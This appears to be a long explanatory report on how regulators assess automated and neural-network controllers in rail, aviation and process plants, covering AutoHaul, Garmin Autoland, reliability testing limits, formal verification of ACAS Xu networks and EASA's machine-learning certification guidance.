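The Office of Rail and Road sets out how operators must keep the track closed when trains run unattended. They must prevent unauthorised people from reaching the line. Platforms need barriers with doors that open with the train's, or equipment that detects anything in the gap or on the track ahead. Workers may not routinely go near unattended trains, and if they must, the trains should normally stop running unattended. After a break in service of more than 24 hours, the operator must run a train without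 passengers to confirm that the line is clear.

The guidance also gives the system more authority to stop than to restart. A train that detects an obstacle brakes automatically. Before it can continue, an authorised person has to record the suspected cause, how it was resolved, and that it is safe to go on. This split suits any machine with a good safe state, because a mistaken stop usually does little harm, while a mistaken restart could kill someone.

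On closed track, the applicant therefore does not have to prove that a machine can recognise everything that might get in front of a train. The operator still needs an evacuation plan for fires, breakdowns and passengers who force the doors, and it must be at least as effective as having staff on board. The regulator also reminds operators that drivers do unassigned jobs, such as noticing damaged track or bad weather. The digital system as a whole has to be at least as safe as one with drivers and signallers.

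Operators do not have to request as much authority as their equipment can support. London's Docklands Light Railway, which opened in 1987, corresponds roughly to grade 3, though the regulator says it is technically capable of grade 4.

Trains that run outside closed track need much more equipment. Europe's Rail's *Results of automatically stabling* (2026) describes a demonstration train that moved between a yard and platforms and ran on a main line at grade 4. It carried stereo cameras and laser scanners to detect signals and obstacles, and a separate collision-avoidance system. Staff at a centre in Utrecht could drive it remotely if the conditions for unattended running no longer held. A company proposing such a train has to show how well its cameras and software recognise signals and obstacles, which a company proposing a metro can largely avoid.

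### Iron-ore trains in Western Australia

The mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless ore trains on its own 1,700 km network in the remote Pilbara region of Western Australia. *Heavy Haul Freight Transportation System*, by Yusuf, MacDonald and colleagues at Hitachi, describes AutoHaul, the system Hitachi developed with Rio Tinto to run these trains. A typical train is 2.5 km long, and staff watch it from Perth, about 1,500 km away. AutoHaul combines standard European signalling with automatic train operation. It stops a train when trackside detectors find an overheated bearing or dragging equipment, when critical equipment fails, when something blocks a level crossing, or when the train hits something.

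Rio Tinto gained experience with automatic trains before it asked for authority to run them without drivers. When the rail regulator accredited driverless operation in May 2018, trains were already covering more than 65 per cent of the network's kilometres in automatic mode, with drivers on board to intervene, as iTnews' *Rio Tinto's autonomous trains get regulatory approval* reported. The first driverless loaded train ran in July, and the company introduced the rest in phases until December. In Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*, a manager said that winning over the regulator had been one of the biggest challenges, with "so many hazards to mitigate".

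The location and cargo removed some of the hardest hazards. Ore trains carry no passengers, so the company did not have to plan for evacuating hundreds of people or for someone getting caught in a door. Few people live near the track, and the company controls both the track and the trains.

Unlike a metro, AutoHaul territory has level crossings that the public can use, 47 of them according to a Rio Tinto presentation by Hughes (2022). The same presentation gives a stopping distance of more than 700 metres for a loaded train. Lasers at the crossings scan for obstructions, and they may prevent some collisions that a driver could not. A driver who first saw a stalled car 500 metres ahead could not stop in time, but a laser can raise the alarm while the train is still far away. Neither can prevent a collision if a motorist drives onto the crossing at the last moment.

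By 2022 the trains had covered more than 30 million km without drivers, Hughes reports. On 13 May 2024 a driverless train hit a broken-down ore train that, according to the regulator, it had been sent to recover. Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case* reports that 22 wagons derailed. The miners' union said that an "on-site override" command had gone to the wrong train and that workers repairing the stranded train had to flee after a mayday call, according to Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024). Rio Tinto said that nobody had been near the collision and that its signalling, software and procedures were safe, but it suspended the override procedure. The regulator told MQ World that its inquiries would focus on how the signalling operated and whether people had followed it.

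If the union is right, the danger came from an unusual operating mode that people use when something has gone wrong. Millions of kilometres of normal running provide little evidence about whether that mode is safe. An application that restricts a controller to a private railway should therefore also state what the controller may do during recovery, maintenance and overrides, and who may be on the track at those times.

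### An emergency landing system

Garmin, an American avionics maker, restricted its Autoland system to landing a small aircraft when the pilot cannot. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, anyone on board can activate it with a button. It can also activate itself if it detects erratic flying or after an automatic emergency descent, but it first checks whether the pilot responds. Once active, it picks an airport, announces the emergency by radio, lands and brakes to a stop.

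The FAA first certified Autoland in May 2020, on the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop. Other models have needed separate approvals. *Emergency Autoland* (Franklin, 2021) describes EASA's certification of the system on the Daher TBM 940. The first piston aircraft with Autoland followed in 2025 and the first twin-engine jet in February 2026, according to *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (AIN, 2026). In September 2026, Pilatus announced that the FAA and EASA had approved the system on its PC-12 Pro (Daleo, 2026, *Emergency Autoland Certified for PC-12 Pro*).

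Autoland has limitations that would disqualify it from routine flying. The FAA warns other pilots that the system cannot see and avoid traffic, does not check notices of closed runways, does not follow air traffic controllers' instructions and cannot detect people or vehicles on the runway. If it loses its satellite signal, it flies straight ahead until the signal returns.

Regulators accepted these gaps because the alternative was an aircraft with nobody able to fly it. Garmin's Phil Straub told The Air Current that the company treated activation as a "post-catastrophic" event, when the chances of survival were already low. That argument let Garmin meet lower reliability standards than those for airliners' automatic landing systems, whose designers aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours and install two or three copies of much of the equipment. Neither Garmin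 nor the FAA would tell the publication which requirements they had relaxed, so outsiders cannot judge how large the concession was.

Restricting Autoland to emergencies makes a much higher failure rate acceptable. Suppose, for illustration, that it crashed in one landing out of a hundred. If pilots used it for every landing, and 2,500 aircraft each made 200 flights a year, there would be 5,000 crashes a year. If it took over only when nobody on board could fly the plane, say five times a year, it would crash about once in twenty years and save nearly everyone who would otherwise have died.

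Autoland's first real emergency, on 20 December 2025, was different from the pilot incapacitation it was designed for. A King Air B200 turboprop lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland engaged by itself and announced "pilot incapacitation" on the radio, but the two pilots had put on oxygen masks and were fully conscious. According to their employer's statement in King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, they decided to leave the system on and monitor it because they faced cloud, ice, mountains and an unexplained loss of pressure. The plane landed safely near Denver.

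The flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation. With two able pilots on board, the system should be compared with how well they would have landed in the same weather, rather than with a certain crash, but its certification did not rest on a comparison with able pilots. Garmin had also given less thought to what a conscious pilot would need. The Air Current found that the manual did not mention that the system cannot abandon a landing and try again, and radio recordings suggest that the crew could not change frequency without cancelling Autoland.

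*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft carried Autoland and this was still the only recorded activation in real operations. One landing is too little evidence for AIN's claim that the system had proved itself, because a system that failed half the time would have an even chance of succeeding on its first attempt. Garmin's flight testing, which began in 2014, is better evidence.

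A company that wants to use a learned controller can adopt these kinds of restriction, but it cannot cite the operating records of AutoHaul and Autoland as evidence for its own system. AutoHaul builds on conventional train control, and The Air Current describes Autoland as deterministic, with an explainable method for choosing airports.

### Authority that grows through habit

The King Air crew had sensible reasons for giving Autoland a wider role than regulators had assumed when they certified it, and they did so within a few minutes. If the practice spreads, pilots may come to treat the system as help for a difficult flight. The Air Current compares Autoland with the whole-aircraft parachute that Cirrus introduced in 1998. Pilots have sometimes used the parachute when they might have managed to land, and its use is now normal. That may well have saved lives, but a regulator who approved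 a device for rare use should find out if its use stops being rare.

An advisory system in a control room can gain authority without anyone deciding to grant it, if operators stop checking its advice. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that operators may do so. By contrast, a company may widen a controller's authority openly and in stages, as ENEOS did with its learned controller in Japan.

Suppose advisory software makes 50 suggestions a day and one in a thousand is dangerously wrong, or about 18 a year. An operator who checks every suggestion and spots nine out of ten bad ones lets about two a year through. After a quiet year she checks only one suggestion in ten and accepts the rest, so about 17 bad suggestions a year reach the valve. The software hasn't changed, and on paper it is still advisory and in region 1 or 3. In practice it has nearly the authority of a controller wired to the valve,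 without the limits and trips that a regulator would have demanded for one.

The plant's records may not show whether operators are checking the suggestions. An operator who accepts 99.9 per cent of them could be checking each one carefully, since nearly all are right. Response times are more informative, because nobody can check a suggestion in two seconds if that means reading three instruments. The most direct test is to insert wrong suggestions, with the valve protected, and count how many the operators catch. A regulator could make such tests a condition of approval and require the company to reapply, as if the system were a controller, when the catch rate falls below the figure in its safety case.

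The three regulators suggest some remedies that work earlier. The AI can show how uncertain it is and sound an alarm when its performance looks doubtful. Training can cover how the AI fails and how to take control from it, and companies can keep minimum qualifications for AI-assisted jobs so that operators still know how to check its advice. None of this helps much if a company cuts staff because the AI has a good record, since the remaining operators will have less time to check. A company that counts its operators as a safeguard against bad advice should have to show that they would still have time to check it after the cuts.

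## What tests and proofs can show about a neural-network controller

An applicant that cannot rely on operators to catch a controller's mistakes has to show that the controller makes very few of them. The simplest evidence is a long run without a failure, and a short calculation gives the strongest claim such a run can support.

### Three divided by the number of hours

Suppose the heated tank's controller has the same small chance, λ, of failing in every hour it runs. The chance that it gets through one hour is 1 − λ. The chance that it gets through n hours in a row is (1 − λ)^n, which for small λ is very close to e^(−λn). An engineer who has watched n failure-free hours does not know λ, but she can work out how large it could be before her clean run would have been an unlikely piece of luck, say one with a chance of only 5 per cent:

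e^(−λn) = 0.05

λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

λ ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the controller would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of running this long without failing. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. The true rate may be much lower, but the test cannot show that.

After 3,000 failure-free hours, or about four months, the engineer can claim only that the controller fails at most once per 1,000 hours. To claim at most one failure per 100,000 hours, the best rate that HSE allows for an ordinary control system, she needs 300,000 failure-free hours. That would take 34 years with one tank, or four months with a hundred identical tanks. The calculation doesn't depend on how the controller works internally, so it applies as well to a neural network as to a few lines of code. It therefore partly addresses the lack of a failure rate for AI components,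 which the nuclear regulators pointed out.

For equipment that acts only when something goes wrong, such as a trip, n is the number of demands instead of hours. The equation becomes (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the probability of failure on demand. It takes 299 successes in a row to support a claim of at most one failure in a hundred demands. Autoland has had a single real activation, so n = 1 and p = 0.95, which means that landing alone rules out only a failure probability above 95 per cent.

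### A billion flight hours

Aviation's target for the most serious failures is no more than one in a billion flight hours. By the same rule, an applicant would need three billion failure-free hours to support a claim of meeting that target. One aircraft flying day and night would take about 342,000 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would take 342 years. If the fleet had a single failure, it would need about 4.7 billion hours in total. That total assumes nobody repaired the software after the failure, because a repaired program is a different program and its count restarts at zero.

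Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, made this argument about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They used a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight. They calculated that a tester running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, then looked for ways to shorten the wait.

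Programmers usually improve software by finding and removing bugs, and one could try to extrapolate from their progress. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. The extrapolation would be even less reliable for a neural network, because retraining it to remove one fault may introduce others.

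A company could also have three teams write the program separately and use the majority output, but the versions' errors would be related. If each version were wrong once in a million runs and the errors were unrelated, two would be wrong together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than chance would produce. Three networks trained on the same simulated tank would all learn the simulation's errors.

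Testing faster than real time is more promising. Butler and Finelli assumed that each test input takes a tenth of a second. At that rate, flight software that handles ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing, but a system that receives one input a month would need 16 days. The heated tank has one reading a minute, so at a tenth of a second per simulated minute, the engineer could run her 300,000 hours in three weeks.

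Computing is now cheap enough to reach even the aviation figure in simulation. A thousand computers, each simulating flight a thousand times faster than real time, would cover three billion hours in about four months. The difficulty is building a simulator that includes even the dangerous situations that arise once in a billion hours, at roughly the right frequency, because engineers can include only situations they have recorded or imagined.

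### Later replies

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached much the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli. Their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours had prompted the 1993 paper. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood) called the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

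According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while another part states that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Aviation's DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting software reliability, on the grounds that existing methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

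Nobody has measured whether the conventional software on airliners fails less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators accept it largely because developers can trace the code to its requirements. A company that proposes a neural network loses much of that traceability and cannot fly enough hours to make up for it.

The strongest objection to the 3/n rule is that it ignores what the engineer knew before the test. Suppose she has good reason to think there is a 90 per cent chance that the controller has no dangerous flaw and a 10 per cent chance that it has one that causes a failure every 1,000 hours on average. After 3,000 hours without a failure, the probability of a flaw drops to about 0.6 per cent. If the suspected flaw would cause a failure only once in ten million hours, the same test leaves the probability at almost exactly 10 per cent, so confidence that the controller has no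 such rare flaw has to come from something other than testing.

### When the hours do not count

The 3/n rule also assumes that the test resembles later service. If a tank controller has run for a year on water, that record gives little evidence of how it will handle a liquid that boils at a lower temperature. Similarly, flying a thousand aircraft on the same sunny route does not show how they would perform in other weather.

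Testers can break this assumption without noticing. *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance…* (Brat, 2021) describes how this happened with networks that classify single video frames. If testers pick frames at random, many test frames come from a fraction of a second before or after a training frame, so the network scores well on images nearly identical to ones it was trained on. Brat's group at NASA separated the training and test frames in time. They also built several test sets, each less like the training data than the last, to see how far conditions could change before performance fell.

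The software also has to stay the same. Retraining resets the count, which matters most for AI models that their makers replace every few months. And somebody has to recognise each failure. If the network opens the valve when it should close it, but the liquid happens to peak at 89 °C, the plant's records may show an hour without failure.

### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification replaces testing on a sample of inputs with a mathematical proof that covers every input in a chosen range. The engineer writes down a property, which consists of that range and a condition the output must meet. For the tank, she might require the valve to be closed whenever the temperature is between 85 and 90 °C, the rate of change is between −5 and 5 degrees a minute, and the steam pressure is within its normal range. A program called a verifier then proves the property, finds an input that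 breaks it (a counterexample), or runs out of time.

The tank's network is small enough to follow the method by hand. Each of its four intermediate nodes is either on, passing on a positive result, or off, passing on zero. Once the verifier assumes which nodes are on, the whole network reduces to one formula:

valve position = a × temperature + b × rate of change + c × pressure + d

Finding the largest value of such a formula over a range is routine. Four nodes have at most 2^4 = 16 combinations of on and off. If the formula doesn't open the valve in any of them, the property holds for every reading in the range, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested.

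A network of 300 nodes, each either on or off, has 2^300 possible combinations, a number with 91 digits. To reduce how many they must check, verifiers look for nodes that stay on or stay off for every input in the range. For example, if a node computes the temperature minus 80 and the temperature ranges from 85 to 90, the node's value stays between 5 and 10. Because that value is always positive, the node is always on, and the verifier can skip every combination in which it is off.

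### The collision-avoidance networks

Researchers first applied this method to a realistic safety system in 2017. Large airliners must carry a device that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and advises them how to avoid a collision. ACAS Xu, the drone version of that device's successor, advises turns to the left or right. Its developers originally stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern that certified aircraft computers might not have enough memory. Neural networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. The developers therefore had the kind of specific reason for using a network that nuclear regulators ask for.

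The prototype had 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network had 300 nodes in six layers. It took in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds, and scored five options: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), and a weak or strong turn to either side. The prototype advised the option with the lowest score.

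Earlier tests of collision-avoidance systems used 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the 3/n rule, even if none of those encounters had ended in failure, the tests would support only a claim that the failure rate was below one in 500,000. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) instead introduced a verifier and used it to check ten properties.

| Property | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Distant, much slower aircraft: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
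| Distant, much slower aircraft: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | False for 35 networks, proved for 1 |
| Aircraft straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
| Aircraft straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network checked |
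| Large vertical separation after a weak left: only "clear of conflict" or weak left | False for the 1 network checked |
| Four others, about distant or nearby aircraft, each checked on one network | All proved |

The verifier, Reluplex, extends a standard method for solving linear equations and inequalities. It lets nodes temporarily break the on/off rule while it searches, repairs them one at a time, and tries both on and off only for a node it has repaired five times. Often it had to try both for only about a tenth of the nodes before the rest were settled. The first property in the table still took 110 hours of computing. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

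The counterexample for the weak-left property confirmed a fault that simulations had already revealed, and the team planned to retrain that network. After the 35 failures of the "never the worst option" property, the team kept the networks and rejected the property. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so after an earlier turn they may prefer another turn even when the other aircraft is far away, and the team decided that this was acceptable. That may well have been right, but when a proof fails, a regulator should ask whether the applicant changed the controller or the requirement.

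The range of conditions a proof covers matters as much as its result. The property about an approaching aircraft covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with each aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. At those speeds they would collide or pass each other in less than a second, and a strong turn changes the heading by only 3 degrees a second. The proof is correct, but it covers a moment when good advice would come too late to help, and not the same aircraft at 5,000 feet, when a turn might still work.

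Each of these proofs also covers a single decision, whereas avoiding a collision takes a sequence of them. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) checked the networks together with the motion of the aircraft, working backwards from unsafe positions, and found that the prototype was unsafe. In one encounter, the networks kept advising a weak right turn while the distance between the aircraft shrank from about 4,200 to 2,500 feet, and changed to a strong right only at about 2,300. Each decision in that sequence could satisfy all ten properties. Katz and colleagues had left the question of whether following the advice prevents collisions to later work.

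### What verifiers can handle now

Teams that build neural-network verifiers compete every year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven. In 2026, each verifier had 116 seconds for each of 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks. Three verifiers answered them all, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to 47. They settled every question that Reluplex had left open.

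Verifiers can also handle some networks much closer to industrial use. Collins Aerospace supplied three networks that estimate an aircraft component's remaining life, each with 60,000 to 262,000 weights and constants. One kind of property specifies how the estimate should change when sensor readings shift in a given direction. Seven verifiers answered all 62 questions about whether a property held, including 17 where it did not.

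Another set of 12 questions addresses the weakness that the ACAS Xu prototype exposed. Each combines a controller with a model of the machine it controls, and a verifier must determine whether the machine will stay within its safety limits from every starting point in a given region. Three verifiers answered all 12. The machines are simple, described by two to six quantities such as position and speed, but so is the heated tank. An engineer could probably now prove that the tank's network keeps a modelled tank below 90 °C, which is much more useful than a proof about valve positions.

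Image-recognition networks remain much harder to verify. The best verifier solved 38 of 60 deliberately difficult problems about image classifiers. These networks had been specially trained to make proofs easier, which reduced their accuracy. One of them classified 84 per cent of its test pictures correctly, but a verifier could prove for only 66 per cent that the answer would stay right if every pixel changed slightly. The competition's largest network has 138 million weights and constants, far fewer than a large language model.

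The main problem with images is defining the property to be proved, which a faster computer would not solve. A company would like to prove that its train stops for every red signal, but nobody can define the set of all pictures that contain one. Researchers instead take a particular picture and prove that small changes to it do not alter the network's answer. In one benchmark for indoor robots, the changes include moving the camera by a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than a train's camera moves whenever the train vibrates.

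Applicants who want proofs should therefore choose a small network with a few measured inputs. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* gave similar advice about conventional software, arguing that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system for it.

A regulator also has to trust the verifier, which is itself a complicated program. In the 2026 competition, the organisers counted one of the winner's answers as incorrect, and 94 of the fourth-placed verifier's. The runner-up had no incorrect answers, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it in two months. The organisers want verifiers eventually to output proofs that a separate program can check. Regulators could then examine a short checking program instead of the whole verifier.

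Rounding causes a subtler problem. Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a controller can violate a property that holds only narrowly on paper. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex itself rounded and could not guarantee its answers. Under the competition's earlier rules, two verifiers could give opposite answers and both be counted correct. An applicant can largely avoid the problem by proving something slightly stricter than necessary, for example that the valve closes at 84.9 °C instead of 85 °C.

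Some networks violate a property only in rare cases that a regulator might tolerate. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes a way to calculate upper and lower limits on the probability that an input leads to a violation, and tests it on the ACAS Xu networks. These limits depend on how often each situation is assumed to occur, so an applicant who uses the method needs good data on real encounters.

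### Explanation tools

Explanation tools are designed to show why a network produced a particular output, often by estimating how much each input contributed. For the tank, a tool might attribute 70 per cent of a decision to close the valve to falling steam pressure and only 10 per cent to the temperature. The engineer would have reason to worry that the network had learned to rely on the wrong instrument, perhaps because pressure always fell before the liquid overheated in the simulation. She could test it with high temperature and steady pressure, and might find a fault that millions of ordinary runs had not revealed.

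A sensible explanation is much weaker evidence than a suspicious one. Suppose a reviewer examines 1,000 decisions chosen at random and every explanation looks reasonable. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.3 per cent of decisions could still have bad reasons behind them, or about four a day for a controller that acts once a minute. This estimate assumes that she would recognise a bad reason and that the tool describes the network's calculation accurately. An inaccurate tool could produce a plausible explanation for a dangerous decision.

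The tank's network can be explained exactly by listing its 16 formulas and the conditions under which each applies. The engineer could check them all against her requirements, which would amount to formal verification. A network with hundreds of nodes has far too many formulas to read, and any explanation short enough for a person to follow has to leave out some of what the network does.

In its early guidance, as Brat summarises it, EASA asks for understandable information about how an AI system reaches its results. EASA also accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "black box" far enough, and may then have to address the remaining risk in other ways, such as with a run-time monitor.

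An explanation of a network's behaviour becomes evidence of safety when someone proves it. A NASA tool called Prophecy searches a trained network for likely rules, such as "inputs in this region always produce this output", and then tries to prove each one. A successful proof guarantees the network's behaviour in that region, and a failed proof gives engineers a promising place to look for faults. Applicants should present explanations as part of their search for faults, and regulators should not accept these explanations as evidence for a claimed failure rate.

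For the heated tank, a convincing application might combine a proof that the network keeps a modelled tank below 90 °C, several months of operation on the real tank to check the model, and a conventional trip to protect against whatever the model leaves out.

| Evidence | What it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| n failure-free hours in service | A failure rate below about 3/n, for the same software in the same conditions | One failure in a billion hours; any rate after retraining or in new conditions |
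| Simulation | Cheap discovery of faults; a low failure rate in the situations simulated | A failure rate in situations that the simulator omits or gets wrong |
| Several versions that vote | Protection against errors that the versions do not share | A failure rate calculated as if their errors were unrelated |
| Proof about the network alone | A stated property, for every input in a stated range | Safety outside that range, with faulty sensors, or over a sequence of decisions |
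| Proof about the network and a model of the plant | That the modelled plant stays within its limits | Safety where the real plant differs from the model |
| Explanation tools | Finding faults and suggesting properties to prove | A failure rate, or a guarantee about decisions nobody examined |

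## How aviation regulators assess machine learning

Aviation regulators are developing a certification procedure for trained networks based on these kinds of evidence. They need a new procedure because a company could follow every step of DO-178C, the standard for ordinary airborne software, and learn almost nothing about whether its network behaves safely.

### Why the software standard does not fit

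DO-178C relies heavily on coverage and on tracing, which breaks down at a neural network's weights. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, attributes this loss of traceability to a machine developing the network's detailed design, whereas people design ordinary software for other people to read and audit.

Coverage measures how much of the code the tests have run. DO-178C grades software from level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to level E, where a failure would not affect safety. At level C, where a failure might injure passengers or greatly increase the crew's workload, tests must run every statement. At level B they must also take every branch, and at level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome.

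These rules work well for the engineer's handwritten controller, which closes the valve above 85 °C. A tester can run the line that closes the valve only by entering a temperature above 85 °C, so covering the code means testing the safety rule. The network's program, however, is a short loop that multiplies, adds and compares the result with zero. A single reading of 70 °C will run every line and take every branch, as long as it leaves one node on and another off. The company could therefore report 100 per cent coverage without testing any temperature above 85 °C.

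Developers can still use DO-178C to show that the program multiplies and adds correctly. SAE International and EUROCAE therefore keep the existing standards for ordinary software and hardware, and add a process for the "machine learning constituent", meaning one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run.

### Learning assurance for a runway finder

Under EASA's approach, called learning assurance, the developer controls and checks the data, the training and the resulting network instead of relying on tracing. EASA applied part of its 2024 guidance to a visual landing guidance system from Daedalean. The system described below is simplified, and its numbers are illustrative.

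A camera in the nose of a small aircraft photographs the ground ahead, and a neural network marks the four corners of the runway in each picture. Ordinary software uses the corners to work out how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path and shows the result to the pilot, who flies the aircraft. This is Level 1 in EASA's terms, assistance to a human.

The company begins by stating the operational domain. It might limit the system to daylight approaches to paved runways with at least 5 km of visibility, from 5 km out until the aircraft is 60 metres above the ground. These limits reduce the amount of data the company needs. They also make a failure less serious, because a pilot who can see the runway can ignore bad guidance that could lead her into a hillside in fog.

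In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA lists its data requirements as traceability, quality controls, labels where necessary, and independent training and test sets. For the runway finder, someone has to mark the runway corners in every training picture, and marking taxiways by mistake can teach the network to confuse them with runways. The company should also reserve some airports entirely for testing. If the network were trained and tested on approaches to the same airport, it could do well by recognising the hangars rather than the runway.

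EASA also wants evidence that the data leave no dangerous gaps. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing the domain into cells and checking how much data falls in each and how stable the network is there. If the company divides six conditions (distance, height, sideways offset, visibility, the sun's height and the runway surface) into five bands each, there are 5^6, or 15,625, cells, and at 100 pictures per cell it needs about 1.6 million. Four more conditions, such as runway width and dirt on the lens, raise the totals to 9.8 million cells and nearly a billion pictures. The company can discard impossible combinations and fill some cells with simulated pictures, but then it has to show that these resemble real ones closely enough.

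During training, the company should record the data, the network's layout, the starting values and every setting of the training program, so that it can reproduce the network it submits. It should also set its performance targets before training, or it may be tempted to set them to match whatever the network achieves.

Verification of the trained network covers generalisation, which is how well it performs on data it has never seen, and robustness, which is whether small disturbances such as blur or glare cause large errors. EASA commissioned the MLEAP research project to find practical ways to assess both. The company should count each approach, rather than each picture, as one test, because glare that misleads the network in one picture will probably mislead it in the next fifty too. At ten pictures a second, recording the last minute of 3,000 approaches yields 1.8 million pictures, but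 3,000 approaches without a serious error support only a claim that such errors occur in no more than one approach in a thousand.

The network must then run on the aircraft's own computer. Companies usually train networks on large machines with precise arithmetic, and may round the weights to fit a small certified processor. If the camera spreads 60 degrees across 2,000 pixels, each pixel covers about 1.6 metres at a distance of 3 km, so rounding that moved a detected corner by ten pixels would shift it 16 metres. Delay also matters. An aircraft flying at 60 metres a second travels 30 metres if the processor takes half a second to analyse an image. The company should repeat its tests on the final hardware and measure the longest time the computer takes. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) covers this step for a network that estimates a helicopter's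 weight.

After approval, EASA expects companies to define measurable performance indicators, look for deviations and keep records. The runway finder could compare its guidance after each landing with the aircraft's recorded satellite position. If it normally misses two runways in 1,000 approaches, a month with eight or more misses in 1,000 would occur by chance only about once in 900 months, so the company should look for a cause. The cause might be a scratched lens, or an airline that has started flying to snowier airports.

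### Explanations for engineers, investigators and pilots

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that users, organisations and authorities need information about a system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs, and that the level of explanation should fit the situation. EASA doesn't ask companies to trace each output to reasons. Its 2024 guidance treats explanations during operation separately from those for development and for use after a flight.

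An engineer developing the runway finder might discover with an explanation tool that the network relies on a car park beside the runway. An accident investigator needs the recorded pictures and outputs. The pilot has only seconds, so the most useful explanation is probably an outline of the detected runway drawn over the camera picture, with a warning when conditions fall outside the approved domain. She can compare the outline with what she sees through the windscreen.

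The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter standard. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose decision-making nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable on board aircraft, in safety systems and in air traffic control. Taken literally, this position would exclude the runway finder, even though the pilot can check every output. The argument is more persuasive for a system that acts before anyone has time to check.

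### Europe's proposed rules

EASA's 2024 guidance isn't binding. On 10 November 2025 it published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. They respond to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law so that these requirements reach aviation through the sector's own rules.

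EASA's proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, which leaves out advanced automation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The proposal includes supervised learning, in which a network trains on examples labelled with the right answers, and unsupervised learning, in which a program looks for patterns in unlabelled data. EASA told Halldale that it was also deliberately and initially limiting how critical an AI system's function may be.

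The runway finder's training method and level are within this scope. The heated tank's controller would be outside it, even if used on an aircraft, because it was trained by reinforcement learning. It would also be Level 3 if it ran without an operator.

The group that helped EASA draft the proposal included the FAA, Boeing, Thales, the training company CAE and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. The public consultation was due to close in February 2026 but closed in March. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had yet to publish its responses to the comments. The Cockpit Association has publicly warned against any rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work.

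The proposal sets general standards for all of aviation. A second one, which EASA planned for 2026 but which had not appeared by September, is supposed to connect them to the rules for each kind of activity. Making those connections is the larger task. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, on subjects from aircraft design to ground handling.

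A company doesn't have to wait for the final rules. EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design feature that existing rules don't adequately cover. The runway finder's developer could agree on evidence with EASA now, but it would be negotiating case by case and couldn't be sure that the final rules would require the same evidence.

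### The joint standard and the American roadmap

Rules of this kind usually leave the detailed engineering to industry standards. SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one for machine learning, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) confirms that it was still unpublished on 2 October.

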